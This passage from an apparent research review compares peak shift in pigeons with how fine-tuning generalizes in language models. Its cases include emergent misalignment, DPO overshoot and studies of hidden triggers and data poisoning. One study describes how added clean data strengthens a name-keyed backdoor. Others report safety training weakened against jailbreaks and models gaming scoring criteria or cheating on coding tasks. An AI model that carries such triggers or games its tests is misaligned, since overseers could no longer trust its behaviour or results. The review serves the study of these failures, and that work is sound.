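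Early stopping doesn't contradict a gradient, because if training strengthens a behavior everywhere in proportion to similarity, the effect on distant prompts may become large enough to detect only after the model has mastered the task. The results of training on bad medical advice fit this explanation. Bad medical advice is closer than insecure code to a test about harm and safety, and training on it misaligned all 12 models, on average 39% of the way through learning the task. No copy kept 90% of the skill and stayed aligned. Schreiber and Goldstein suggest that behaviors closest to the training task degrade first.

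Two other runs are harder to explain this way. The model's score on a truthfulness test had already dropped when the model had learned 6% of the task in one run and none of it in the other. A gradient centered on the trained task should not change distant behavior before it changes performance on the task itself. These two results could be due to chance, or some early change could have affected the whole model.

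Zhang and colleagues also found more misalignment in models that fitted their training data more closely. Farthing and Hearst suggested that longer training makes control by S+ and S− more specific in pigeons, but training these networks past mastery seems to make control less specific.

### Good behavior across subjects

Beneficial behavior can spread widely too. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for its own good answers, on OpenAI models. They replaced 5% of the usual training data with conversations that rewarded traits such as truthfulness, caution and openness to correction. The resulting model did better on 44 of 53 evaluations than a model given the same amount of ordinary training. Thirty of the gains were statistically significant, and the model did significantly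 worse on three evaluations.

The gain was 20 percentage points on new examples of the trained traits and averaged 9 points on the separate evaluations. This drop could be a generalization gradient, but the evaluations don't share a scale. Difference in subject matter predicted little. A version trained only on health conversations improved on 17 of 19 evaluations outside health. Its score for not cheating on impossible coding tasks rose from 0.14 to 0.40, while its score on general alignment questions rose from 0.94 to 0.98. The second gain may be smaller only because that score had little room to rise.

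The reward mattered more than the content of the conversations. Training on the full set of conversations but rewarding general helpfulness instead produced no significant gain on the evaluations checked. The model may have learned a broad category of good behavior. But admitting uncertainty about a medical claim and admitting that a coding task is impossible may also be close together in its activations, even though their subjects are far apart. Nobody has measured that distance for these models.

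### How changing one answer changes others

In *Local Edits, Global Spillover*, Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues compare two inputs by whether the parameter changes that correct the answer to one would also change the answer to the other.

Suppose a model multiplies each of two input numbers by a separate parameter and adds the results. Fine-tuning has to raise its output for the input (1, 1) by 1. The smallest change that does this adds 0.5 to each parameter, which also changes the output for other inputs.

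| Input | Distance from (1, 1) | Change in output |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1), trained | 0 | 1 |
| (2, 0) | 1.41 | 1 |
| (1, −1) | 2 | 0 |
| (3, 3) | 2.83 | 3 |

The output changes the most for the furthest input and doesn't change at all for a closer one. The change depends on the gradient, which lists how much the output would change if each parameter rose slightly. In this model, the gradient is the same as the input. Training moves the parameters along the gradients of the training examples, so the output for another input changes if its gradient points partly the same way. With a single training example, this is Spence's sum with one term, where the similarity of two inputs is the overlap of their gradients.

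Awasthi and colleagues define the fine-tuning tangent space as the set of directions in which the examples can move the parameters. For each direction, one averages the squared change that a step of length 1 makes in the outputs for the other inputs. The smallest of these averages is γ², and γ is the tangent-space overlap. In the example, the only direction is through (1, 1). If half of the other inputs are (3, 3) and half are (1, −1), a step of length 1 changes their outputs by 4.24 and 0. The squared changes are 18 and 0, which average to 9, so γ is 3.

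For a model like this one,

average squared change elsewhere ≥ (γ · r / σ)²

where r is the size of the errors that fine-tuning has to correct, and σ is the most that a step of length 1 can change the training outputs. The ratio r/σ is a minimum for how far the parameters must move. Here r is 1 and σ is 1.41, so the bound is 4.5. The actual changes are 3 and 0, and the average of their squares is also 4.5.

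The proof for more complicated models has the same structure. The parameters must move at least a certain distance to correct the errors. If they don't move too far, nearly all of that movement stays within the tangent space, where every direction changes the other outputs by at least an amount that depends on γ. The bound then has the same form, multiplied by a constant. It applies to gradient descent on squared error with few examples. Keeping the parameters close to their original values doesn't remove the effect, because the correction requires a minimum movement.

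Awasthi and colleagues tested this on a linear model, a two-layer network and a small network with one attention layer, the component that lets language models combine information from different words. They trained each model on two populations of random inputs, A and B, then changed the correct answers for a few inputs from A and measured how much the outputs for B changed. In one set of tests, each population varied mainly along six directions, and the researchers varied how many the two shared. With 32 changed answers, the average squared change on B in the network with attention rose from 0.006 with no shared directions to 0.149 with all six shared. Penalizing parameter movement reduced it, but large overlaps still caused large changes on B.

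In the other set, A and B had the same center but B was more spread out, so its inputs were on average further from the training examples. The changes on B grew with this distance. This resembles the way animals' responses can keep rising with loudness, though the comparison is an inference, since Awasthi and colleagues do not discuss animals. Their result shows that distance between inputs can be misleading when the inputs differ in size as well as pattern.

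### What researchers can measure before training

Distance in activations has the best evidence in language models. It can be calculated from the original model and the training prompts before fine-tuning, and it predicted how harm was spread across many prompts. Li and colleagues' main correlations use the layer that worked best for each model, so activation distance has not been shown to work as a forecast with every choice fixed in advance. The trend also appeared across many other layers, so the choice of layer probably affects how strong the trend is more than whether it exists.

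The result also depends on the distance formula. For Gemma trained on insecure code, straight-line distance gave the opposite result, with more harmful answers further from the training data. Gemma's activations for different prompts pointed in almost the same direction but varied a lot in length, so straight-line distance mostly measured length. Prompts with longer activations also got more harmful answers, with a correlation of 0.75 across bins. Li and colleagues leave the cause open. Ghirlanda and Enquist's overlap would also rise with length, because it multiplies the strengths of two patterns, whereas the angle between them doesn't depend on strength.

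Finding the direction that predicted the effect of small wording changes requires harm scores from the fine-tuned model, so it can't be done in advance. Zhang and colleagues' regression has the same limitation. Their measure of overlap with the training prompts' main directions can be computed in advance, but so far it has only predicted changes in activations.

Tangent-space overlap has the strongest theory behind it and can be calculated before training, but Awasthi and colleagues did not test it on large language models. Calculating it for these models would take a lot of memory and computation, because each gradient of a 32-billion-parameter model contains 32 billion numbers. The bound also gets weaker as the number of training examples grows, since γ depends on the direction with the least effect, and the emergent misalignment datasets contain thousands of examples.

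Graham and colleagues tried a way to predict the effect of fine-tuning that takes less compute and needs no measure of distance. They put five of the training examples in the original model's prompt and looked at how its answers changed. The answers moved in the same direction as after fine-tuning, but much less, and fine-tuning produced extreme answers that prompting did not.

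## Whether training on contrasts pushes behavior past the trained examples

Most of the fine-tuned models described so far learned by imitating examples. Preference tuning also contrasts favored examples with rejected ones, so it can show whether a trained behavior peaks just past the favored examples, keeps growing, or levels off. The three explanations of peak shift disagree about which of these should happen.

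### Chosen and rejected responses as S+ and S−

In the earlier comparison between preference tuning and discrimination training, the chosen response corresponds to S+ and the rejected response to S−.

Hanson's pigeons could respond only to the lights he showed them, so he had to test lights beyond S+ to find the displaced peak. A language model writes its own responses, so a displaced preference shows up directly in what it writes.

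DPO scores a response y to a prompt x by how much more likely training has made it:

r(x, y) = β · log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x))

Here π₀(y|x) is the probability that the starting model gives response y to prompt x, π(y|x) is that probability after training, and β is a constant that the developer sets. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) calls r an implicit reward because DPO has no separate model that grades responses. The training loss falls as r for the chosen response increases relative to r for the rejected one.

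The DPO loss depends only on the gap between the scores of the chosen and rejected responses, so it can fall while both become less likely. *DPO-Shift* (2025) found that, on test data, the average likelihood of both chosen and rejected responses was lower after DPO than before. The lost probability must go to responses in neither set, and the loss does not specify which. For example, if a model is trained to prefer an answer with three headings to one with two, the likelihood that it will write one with ten depends entirely on how it generalizes.

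### Three headings over two

Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, ran almost exactly this test. They counted the bold section headings in answers from a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Every prompt ended with a request to include bolded sections, and the model averaged 5.9 headings per answer. To make training data, they had the same model write answers with an exact number of headings, and a program checked the counts. They then fine-tuned copies of the model on 16,384 examples, either by imitation (SFT) or by preference tuning (DPO), and counted the headings in answers to new prompts.

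| Training | Average number of headings |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| Imitate answers with 2 headings | 2.9 |
| Imitate answers with 3 headings | 4.4 |
| Imitate answers with 9 headings | 24.6 |
| Prefer 3 headings over 2 | 81.1 |
| Prefer 2 headings over 3 | 1.1 |
| Prefer one answer with 3 headings over another with 3 | 6.1 |

Geng and colleagues trained a model to prefer answers with three headings over answers with two, and it then produced 27 times as many headings as the preferred answers contained. In one example they print, the count rose from 5 to 89, and nearly every word became a heading. Training the model to imitate the same three-heading answers lowered the count, so the increase came from the contrast. Reversing the preference reversed the effect, and training on pairs with equal numbers of headings had almost no effect.

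To average 81.1 headings, the model must have learned more than a preference for three or more headings over two or fewer. Suppose that the number of headings in the starting model's answers follows a Poisson distribution, the usual pattern for counts of independent events, with an average of 5.9. By the definition of r, training multiplies the probability of each answer by exp(r/β) and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. If each additional heading multiplies exp(r/β) by the same factor k, the new average is 5.9 · k, so an average of 81.1 requires k to be about 14. If the model had instead learned only to favor answers with three or more headings by a factor of 14, its average would have risen to just 6.2.

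Summed similarity doesn't explain the result any better. If the positive and negative tendencies are bell curves of equal height, centered on three and two headings, the favored number lies about one standard deviation above them. Putting it near 81 would require a standard deviation of nearly 80 headings, and curves that wide are almost flat over the range of headings an answer can hold. The result fits a learned direction, or a relational rule such as "the more headings, the better", which predicts the same rise.

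One row of the table does not fit an explanation based on contrasts. The model that imitated nine-heading answers overshot to 24.6 headings, though it saw no rejected examples. Imitation does involve an implicit contrast, because each step makes the example more likely and what the model would otherwise have written less likely. But that push should stop once the model's answers match the examples, and the models that imitated two or three headings never overshot.

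A few answers with very many headings could explain the overshoot. If 8% of the answers had 200 headings and the rest had nine, the average would be about 24. Geng and colleagues report only averages, so this is a guess. They also chose each model's training settings by its validation results, and in this experiment they defined quality as having more headings. If they chose settings on that basis, the choice favored extreme runs and may have inflated the 81.1 too. That would not explain why training a model to prefer three headings over two raised the count, while training it to imitate answers with three lowered it.

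### Better answers from two worse ones

Geng and colleagues were more interested in general quality than in the number of headings. Their delta learning hypothesis holds that the difference in quality between two paired responses (the delta) can improve a model even when neither response is as good as what the model already writes and imitating the better one would make the model worse.

In one test, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered 50,000 prompts, and each answer was paired with one from the smaller 3B model in the same family. Training the larger model to prefer its own answers raised its average over eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 64.3. Training it to imitate its own answers lowered the average to 62.7, and training it to prefer the smaller model's answers lowered it to 63.2. The gain is small, but the training included no preferred answer better than the model could already write.

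A larger test, starting from the open model Tülu-3-8B-SFT, gave a larger gain. The model averaged 57.2 over 11 benchmarks before DPO. Qwen 2.5 3B, which averaged 57.5, wrote the chosen responses, and Qwen 2.5 1.5B, which averaged 45.8, wrote the rejected ones. After DPO, the Tülu model averaged 63.4, slightly more than the 63.0 it reached with its developers' preference data, which came from much larger models with GPT-4o as the judge.

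The averages combine tasks where training went past the chosen examples with tasks where it did not. On AlpacaEval 2, which measures how often a judge prefers a model's answers, the Tülu model rose from 12.2 to 36.1, while the model that wrote the chosen responses scored 17.8. On a test of competition mathematics, the Tülu model rose from 31.2 to 42.6, still well below the other model's 63.1.

Training on these contrasts may also have brought out abilities that the Tülu model already had. Geng and colleagues noticed that the chosen responses sometimes worked through a problem where the rejected ones gave only the answer. A stronger model that picks up this habit can apply its own knowledge at each step, which would raise its scores without any extrapolation of knowledge. This explanation is an inference, and nobody has tested how much of the gain it accounts for.

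Contrasts can also teach unwanted differences. The same training cut the Tülu model's average resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) from 90.1 to 74.7. Geng and colleagues suggest this happened because Qwen 3B is easier to jailbreak than Qwen 1.5B, so training the Tülu model to prefer Qwen 3B's answers also trained it to be easier to jailbreak. That can't be the whole cause, because resistance also fell, to 82.0, when they used a Llama pair in which the preferred model was the more resistant one. They suspect the prompts in the Tülu data also contribute.

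### Why a difference between two poor teachers can help

Geng and colleagues back up the experiments with a proof in a much simpler setting. A student model sorts random inputs into two classes using a list of weights, which is a direction in space. Its accuracy depends only on the angle between this direction and the correct one. Two teachers, each with its own direction, label the inputs, and the student is trained to prefer the better teacher's labels to the worse one's.

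On average, each training step moves the student's weights along

v = θc − θr

where θc and θr are the directions of the better and worse teachers, scaled to length 1. Both teachers may point far from the correct direction, but the better one points further toward it, so their difference does too. This is close to the overlap model, in which responding grows along the line from S− to S+ and it does not matter whether S+ is a good stimulus in itself. (Geng and colleagues do not make this comparison.)

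The difference v also contains the teachers' errors. In a high-dimensional space, these errors are unlikely to align with the student's own, so they do little harm at first. Geng and colleagues calculate that for a student with 80% accuracy and teachers with 70% and 60%, at least 90% of teacher pairs will help the student if the space has more than 2,000 dimensions.

Moving too far along v can still lower the student's accuracy. If the teachers' errors are unrelated to each other and to the student's, the formula predicts that accuracy peaks at 80.2% after a short move, returns to 80% after a move twice as long, and approaches 57%, below both teachers, if the student keeps moving forever. The student's weights move in the same direction throughout, so only accuracy peaks. The proof uses a loss whose gradient never shrinks, while DPO's gradient shrinks once the model clearly prefers the chosen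 responses, so a real model should slow down by itself. The theory therefore supports a modest, temporary improvement and doesn't predict a gain as large as the six points in the Tülu experiment.

### Large gaps, small gaps and the pigeon's S−

Geng and colleagues built 21 datasets, one for each possible pair among seven Qwen models, and had GPT-4o score the responses from 1 to 5. Larger score gaps between the chosen and rejected responses led to better benchmark results until the gap reached about 0.55 points, after which results leveled off.

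This looks like the opposite of the animal findings, in which the peak moves further when S− is close to S+, but a quality gap isn't a distance between stimuli. Two responses can be equally good and differ in most other ways, and the average similarity between the chosen and rejected texts was almost identical in the four datasets for which Geng and colleagues report it. When two responses are about equally good, most of their differences are unrelated to quality, so the direction from one to the other is a poor guide to improvement. Hanson's two lights, by contrast, differed only in wavelength. Geng and colleagues also measured how useful the change was, while the animal experiments measured how far the peak moved.

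Research on where DPO moves probability is a better comparison. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) trained three models on one-word answers to a single prompt, which asked whether the model agreed with a statement. When they trained a model to prefer "No" over "Never", the probability of "Yes" often rose sharply. In OLMo-1B, the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01.

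They explain this with the vectors that a model uses to represent words. Apart from an amount that is the same for every other word, the log-probability of a word z changes in proportion to

W(z) · (W(chosen) − W(rejected))

where W(z) is the vector for z. This has the same form as the index in the overlap model. To see why "Yes" can gain, suppose that a word's vector is a single number for how affirmative it is, with −2 for "Never", −1 for "No" and +1 for "Yes". The difference between "No" and "Never" is +1, so training pushes toward affirmation, which favors "Yes" and works against "No". Real vectors have thousands of entries, but the example shows how the strongest response can land beyond S+ on the side away from S−, on a word that means the opposite of what the trainer wanted.

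Razin and colleagues also prove that the probability of the chosen response tends to fall more when the chosen and rejected responses are more alike, by a measure based on the model's activations. They confirmed this on groups of 512 pairs from two standard preference datasets. Ranking the groups by this measure gave the same order as ranking them by the size of the drop, and in the least similar groups the chosen responses became more likely. Similarity in wording did not predict the drop. This is the closest match in language models to the larger shift in pigeons when S− is close to S+, though the comparison is again an inference.

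The effect can weaken safety training. Razin and colleagues had Llama-3-8B-Instruct write two answers to each unsafe prompt in a set, then trained it to prefer refusals. For more than 70% of the prompts, both answers were already refusals, so most pairs contrasted one refusal with another. Training cut the model's refusal rate from 74.4% to 33.4%. The rate did not drop when they trained on only the 5% of pairs that were least alike. In the Geng experiments, two datasets made the Tülu model worse. In both datasets, strong models wrote the rejected answers as well as the chosen ones (72B paired with 32B or 14B). Both sets of answers became less likely during training, as Razin and colleagues would expect of similar pairs.

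*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) found that one training step on a single preference pair made the chosen response and others close to it in meaning more likely, while unrelated responses barely changed. This looks like an ordinary generalization gradient around S+. With many pairs, the spread from one can interfere with another, which the paper suggests is another reason chosen responses lose probability.

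### Training a model on its own answers again and again

If contrasts push a model past its examples, repeating the process should push it further. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* ("idempotent" means that repeating an operation changes nothing further). They gave models a trait, such as superstitious optimism or a mystical, effusive tone they called bliss, and then trained each new model on the previous one's output for several rounds. For each trait, GPT-4o-mini scored the answers to 12 questions from 1 to 100. A trait counted as amplified if its score in the fourth round or later was at least 15 points above the score of the first model with the trait.

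Without contrasts, amplification was rare. It happened in 12 of 270 trials in which models trained on synthetic documents. Models that imitated chat answers sometimes amplified a trait, but the result was sensitive to small changes. A model trained on 24 examples of superstitious optimism became more superstitious over the rounds, but with 26 examples the trait disappeared. When Roe and colleagues repeated their successful chat runs with new random seeds, amplification recurred in 43 of 170 runs that reused the first model and in one of 170 that retrained it. With more data per round, traits usually held steady, in some runs for 20 rounds.

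The results differed with continual DPO, a form of preference tuning. Each round trained the latest model further, using its responses as the chosen ones and the initial model's as the rejected ones. This reliably amplified superstitious optimism and bliss over a wide range of settings, but amplified misanthropy only moderately and misalignment minimally. In some runs the trait rose to an extreme level and stayed there.

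Continual DPO is a clear example of movement past S+. The model generates the chosen responses it then trains on, so it starts at S+, and any increase in the trait moves it past that point. Continued training alone was not enough, since models that kept training on their own synthetic documents without restarting showed no significant amplification.

Amplification nearly vanished when each round of DPO restarted from the initial model. It appeared in only one configuration, with a constant learning rate and a large dataset for each round, and even then scores stopped rising after the second round. Roe and colleagues explain that in the continual version, each round moves the model in the same direction from where the last one ended, so the changes add up.

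A single round in the restarted runs was probably too weak to show whether a model would overshoot its examples, so these runs don't necessarily contradict the heading experiment, in which one round produced a very large overshoot. The restarted runs used a few hundred pairs per round or fewer, compared with 16,384 examples for the headings, and trait scores in the early rounds stayed close to the initial model's. The heading pairs also differed in one easily copied feature, while a personality trait involves many.

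Most of the amplified models also deteriorated in other ways. The model that became most superstitious through imitation answered almost entirely in emojis associated with luck, and models amplified through synthetic documents became terse and repetitive. Continual DPO did less damage. Its answers usually still scored high for coherence, but their sentences became much shorter by the fourth round, and coherence dropped sharply in three runs of the superstition experiment with more extreme settings. Roe and colleagues therefore consider continual DPO the most worrying case, since a model can become much more biased while still appearing to work. They used small datasets and models of up to 70 billion parameters, so their results don't show what happens in the much larger training runs of leading developers.

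### Peak shift is not reward over-optimization

Reward model over-optimization is a related problem that is easy to confuse with peak shift. Developers often train a reward model to predict which answers people will prefer, then train a language model to score well on it. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied the effects of optimizing too far in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Because human judgments are expensive to collect, they used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of people, trained a second reward model on its labels, and tracked the gold score while they optimized against the second model. Optimizing too hard against an imperfect stand-in can lower the score it is meant to approximate. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes over-optimization as the true objective first improving and then getting worse as training on the stand-in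 continues.

Over-optimization, unlike peak shift, requires a gap between the learned reward and what the developers wanted, and a search that finds where the two differ. A displaced peak in the learned reward is one error that such a search can exploit, but there are many others, including random mistakes about unfamiliar answers. Peak shift can also happen without over-optimization. In the heading experiment, Geng and colleagues defined quality as the number of headings, so 81 headings counted as a success, however bad the answers were to read.

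DPO blurs the distinction because it has no separate reward model to search, but Rafailov and colleagues still found over-optimization. They trained models of three sizes to summarize Reddit posts, using DPO and two similar methods, and had GPT-4 judge the summaries. For each method they tried seven values of β, which sets how tightly training limits a model's movement from its starting point. They measured that movement by KL divergence, a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. As models moved further away, their summaries got better and then worse. Models with a loose limit were often at their best after a quarter of one pass through the data.

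That hump in quality resembles a generalization gradient with a displaced peak, but its horizontal axis is the amount of change in the model, while the axis of a pigeon's gradient is the color of the light. Quality would also form a hump if the model's tendency to use headings only kept rising, because readers like a few headings and dislike 80.

Another of their findings is closer to the pigeon question. The length of an answer alone predicted its implicit reward much better in the smallest model than in larger ones, and better in models with a tight limit on movement. They suggest that models with limited capacity extrapolate more on simple features. In a toy version, they trained a small network on a single preference between two sequences. DPO and the other two methods all moved substantial probability to sequences outside that pair and made both trained sequences less likely.

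Simple features also matter outside the laboratory. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of a writing habit in research papers, summarizes earlier findings that people and reward models favor longer answers, lists and bold text, and that preference tuning can amplify these features. Much of the measured benefit of preference tuning comes from longer answers. But models do not always amplify whatever raters like. *DCRM* (2025) compared the differences between chosen and rejected responses with the changes in a model's answers after training, and found that the more common a difference was in the pairs, the more the model picked it up. This is evidence against the idea that models learn one feature and ignore the rest. It doesn't show how far the model takes each feature, and in the heading experiment the number of headings was the only difference the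 researchers built into the pairs.

### How to tell a peak from a continuing rise

Heading use seems to have kept rising until the answers had no words left to turn into headings. Under continual DPO, scores also rose, until they reached the top of the scoring range in some runs and the text became incoherent in others. Neither experiment showed a peak like the one in Hanson's pigeons, at a moderate value just past the chosen examples. But such a peak would have been hard to detect, because both experiments recorded what the models wrote, not how they rated answers along the whole range.

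An experiment closer to Hanson's would train a model to prefer three headings over two, then test it on answers written by another model. The other model would answer new prompts with 0, 1, 2, 3, 5, 10, 20, 40 and 80 headings, keeping the content and length as similar as possible, and the researchers would calculate the implicit reward r for each answer. If the trained model generalizes by summed similarity, r should peak a little above three headings and then fall. If it learned a direction or a relational rule, r should keep rising, and if it learned a category such as "three or more", r should plateau. Length matters because r is summed over every word, so a longer answer can get a more extreme score for reasons unrelated to headings.

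Repeating the experiment with three headings preferred over none would test whether a more distant S− produces a smaller shift, as it does in animals. Scoring copies saved at several points in training would detect a peak that appears early and later disappears.

The fixed answers would also separate the model's preference from the effects of writing one word at a time, since each heading it has already written may make another more likely. If r peaked at five headings but the same model still produced 80 when writing freely, most of the excess would come from this feedback, not from a preference for 80 headings. The feedback could also explain why the model that only imitated nine-heading answers wrote 24.6.

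## Whether behavior stays within the context in which it was trained

Every prompt in the heading experiment asked for bolded sections, so the results don't show whether the model would also have overused headings when nobody asked for any. A developer usually wants a trained behavior to appear in some contexts and not in others. If the model generalizes by summed similarity to its training examples, the behavior should become gradually less common between those contexts, whereas if it has inferred a rule, the change should be abrupt. Experiments on pigeons suggest that the outcome depends heavily on which contrasts the training includes.

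### A tone that was always on

Jenkins and Harrison's 1960 experiment, in which pigeons earned food for pecking during a 1,000 Hz tone but not during silence, had another group of birds. These heard the tone whenever the key was lit, so they never had a chance to peck without it. The researchers then tested both groups with tones from 300 to 3,500 Hz. *Attention & Categorization*, a university textbook chapter, reports that the birds trained without a contrast pecked equally at every pitch, while the others produced a gradient around the trained tone. (The chapter gives the unrewarded stimulus as a 950 Hz tone, but in the 1960 experiment it was silence.)

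The birds with the steep gradient had never heard another pitch go unrewarded, so training with the tone against silence can't have taught them about pitch directly. The Rescorla–Wagner rule can explain the result as it explained pecking at a white line on a green key. During periods of silence without food, the lit key and the chamber lose associative strength, which leaves the tone in control of pecking. Without such periods, the key and the chamber keep their strength, and most of the pecking continues when the pitch changes.

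A stimulus can also lose the control it already has over behavior. In *Attention Shifts in a Maintained Discrimination* (1969), pigeons earned food only when a light of one color came with a sound of one pitch. The experimenters then held either the light or the sound at its rewarded value and kept varying the other. In later tests, the constant stimulus had lost much of its control over the birds' pecking.

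Color is a partial exception, because Guttman and Kalish's pigeons saw a single wavelength in training and still produced a bell curve. Perhaps they had learned to tell colors apart before the experiment. The textbook chapter describes several tests of this with newly hatched birds. Riley and Leuin raised and trained birds under light of 589 nm only, and the birds still pecked more at 569 nm than at 550 nm. Kerr, Ostapoff and Rubel raised birds with a single sound and found flat gradients for sound. So some features seem to gain at least a little control without any contrast, while others seem to need it. A language model trains on an enormous range of text before fine-tuning, which makes it more like a bird raised among many colors and sounds. I infer from this analogy that it will be hard to guess in advance which parts of a prompt gain control over its behavior.

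### Creature words without the Nerdy prompt

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a behavior that the company rewarded in one context and then found in others. From GPT-5.1 onward, its models increasingly mentioned goblins, gremlins and similar creatures in their metaphors. After GPT-5.4, OpenAI noticed that these mentions were concentrated among users who had chosen the "Nerdy" personality, which added a system prompt asking for playful, enthusiastic answers. Nerdy answers made up 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but contained 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin", about 78 times as many per response as other answers.

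The mentions of goblins and gremlins came from a reinforcement learning reward that OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy style. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, the reward tended to score answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than other answers to the same problem. OpenAI applied the reward only under the Nerdy prompt, but over the course of training, mentions without the prompt rose by nearly the same proportion as mentions with it.

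Whether that counts as narrow or broad generalization depends on the measure. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that training raised creature mentions from 1% to 10% of Nerdy answers and from 0.01% to 0.1% of the others. The rise is 9 percentage points in one context and 0.09 in the other, so the habit looks specific to the prompt. But both rates grew tenfold, and the hundredfold ratio between them existed before training. On this reading, the prompt gained no control over what the reward taught, much as pitch gained no control over the birds that always heard the tone. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that training penalized creature words when the prompt was absent. The comparison with pigeons is an inference, and OpenAI doesn't publish the two underlying rates.

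Some of the spread probably had little to do with generalization, because developers reuse a model's answers as examples for later fine-tuning. Some rewarded answers containing creature words became examples to imitate, and the next round of training reinforced the habit directly. OpenAI found many such examples in GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data, which also mentioned raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality but still mentioned goblins and gremlins more than GPT-5.4 had. Because of this feedback loop, the parallel rise within training is better evidence of generalization than the increase in GPT-5.5.

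### Prompts that confine a behavior

In other cases a trained behavior appears only when a cue is present, and some developers rely on this. In inoculation prompting, they fine-tune a model on examples of an unwanted behavior, with an added instruction that asks for that behavior, and leave the instruction out when people use the model. Because the instruction accounts for the behavior, fitting the examples should require less change to how the model behaves in general.

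Part of the apparent benefit of inoculation prompting can come from the change of prompt alone. If the same sentence opens every training example, the model may learn to behave in the trained way mainly when that sentence is present, whatever it says. For instance, an irrelevant line casting the model as a chess player can reduce the broad misalignment that follows training on bad medical advice. Fixed inoculation prompts can suppress wanted traits for the same reason. Models trained to answer both playfully and in French, with a prompt that inoculated against playfulness, showed much less of both traits once the prompt was removed. Using thousands of rewordings of the prompt restored most of the French and only a little of the playfulness, but in most other set-ups the unwanted trait returned as well. Testing without the training prompt is therefore not enough to determine whether the model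 failed to learn a behavior or learned it for only one context.

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues tested the second possibility (*Conditional misalignment*, 2026). They fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes in which every fish dish contained a poisonous ingredient and every other dish was normal. When fish dishes made up 20% of the data, the model gave no misaligned answers to standard test questions. But when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none when the user mentioned being bored on a road trip.

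They also mixed insecure code with ordinary, helpful chat. Even when 90% of the data was insecure code, fewer than 0.4% of GPT-4o's answers to standard questions were misaligned, but 25.0% were misaligned when a system prompt asked for answers in a code template. The 10% of ordinary chat hid the misalignment from the standard questions without removing it. Further training on 10,000 benign conversations reduced misaligned answers under the code template to 0.41%.

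Their results on inoculation prompting are odder. The training data mixed 90 answers that match Adolf Hitler's biography, each harmless alone, with 3,000 ordinary examples. Without inoculation, the model gave Hitler as its name in 31% of answers when the prompt used the same formatting as the 90 examples. Inoculated models almost never gave that name without a system prompt, but gave it nearly every time with the inoculation prompt. Prompts that shared some of its wording also brought out the persona, as did prompts with the opposite meaning.

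A model that had learned the rule "take on this character when told to" should not take on the character when told not to. The instruction's resemblance in form to the training cue explains the result better, so the evidence here favors a gradient around the cue. The width of that gradient is hard to predict. Given one loosely related prompt, some of the trained models never claimed to be Hitler, while others did so up to 90% of the time. When the inoculation prompt was worded differently, only very close variants of it brought the persona back.

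### Clean data that strengthens a cue

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found cases where adding good training data strengthens the effect of bad data instead of diluting it. They told a small open model, Qwen3-8B, to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for users with one particular first name. The lists contained no German, but a model can pick up a trait from such data if it has the same starting point as the model that wrote it. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy on 5,000 of the lists, and it never answered in German. After they added 100,000 lists that the unmodified model had written for other users, the copy answered 72% of ordinary questions in German when the prompt contained the name, and none when it did not. Training on only the original 5,000 lists for the same number of steps still produced no German.

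Clarke and colleagues explain this with a simple regression, in which the model can attribute the trait to the task (continuing lists of numbers) or to the trigger (the name). When the clean examples match the poisoned ones in everything else, their formula amounts to dividing the credit in these proportions:

task : trigger : unexplained = 1/(a + n) : 1/c : 1/p

Here p is the number of poisoned examples, n is the number of clean ones, and a and c are penalties for changing how the model treats the task and the trigger, respectively. They assume that c is much larger than a because a name is a small part of a prompt and needs a bigger adjustment to have the same effect. With their illustrative values of a = 50 and c = 1,500, and with p = 5,000, the credit divides as follows.

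| Clean examples | Credit to the task | Credit to the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96% | 3% |
| 1,000 | 52% | 37% |
| 5,000 | 19% | 63% |
| 100,000 | 1% | 76% |

An ordinary question can contain the name but not the number task, so only the trigger's share shows up in the test. Clarke and colleagues point out the likeness to the Rescorla–Wagner rule. Jenkins and Harrison's birds fit the same account, although their result looks like the reverse. Without a contrast, the birds pecked at everything and the model showed nothing. The birds took their test in the chamber that had gained the credit, while the model's test left the number task out. (That explanation is an inference.)

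The contrast works best when the clean examples closely resemble the bad ones. In another experiment, Clarke and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on examples of gaming a test's scoring criteria, under an inoculation prompt. With no clean data, 6.7% of the model's answers under that prompt were misaligned. The figure was 15.7% when clean answers to the same kind of task made up 80% of the data. Replacing those clean answers with general instructions gave 9.7%, with coding instructions 8.8%, and with math word problems 6.0%.

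The effect also occurs outside language. A small network that classifies handwritten digits was trained on 500 digits from 0 to 4 that had a white patch in one corner and were mislabeled as 7. It then labeled 9.8% of patched digits from the other classes as 7. Adding 9,000 correctly labeled digits from 0 to 4, without the patch, to the training data raised that to 60.5%. Adding the same number of digits from the other classes instead lowered it to 6.2%.

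The regression puts the best mixture at about half poisoned data, but the German experiment peaked at 30%. It also doesn't predict that another small model, Gemma, learned the trait from 50,000 poisoned lists with no clean data. It does suggest an explanation, which nobody has tested, for why a fixed system prompt can gain control without clean examples, whereas a constant stimulus loses control over a pigeon. A whole sentence is a larger part of the input than a name, so the penalty c should be smaller and the prompt should get more of the credit from the start.

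### Bird names and the nineteenth century

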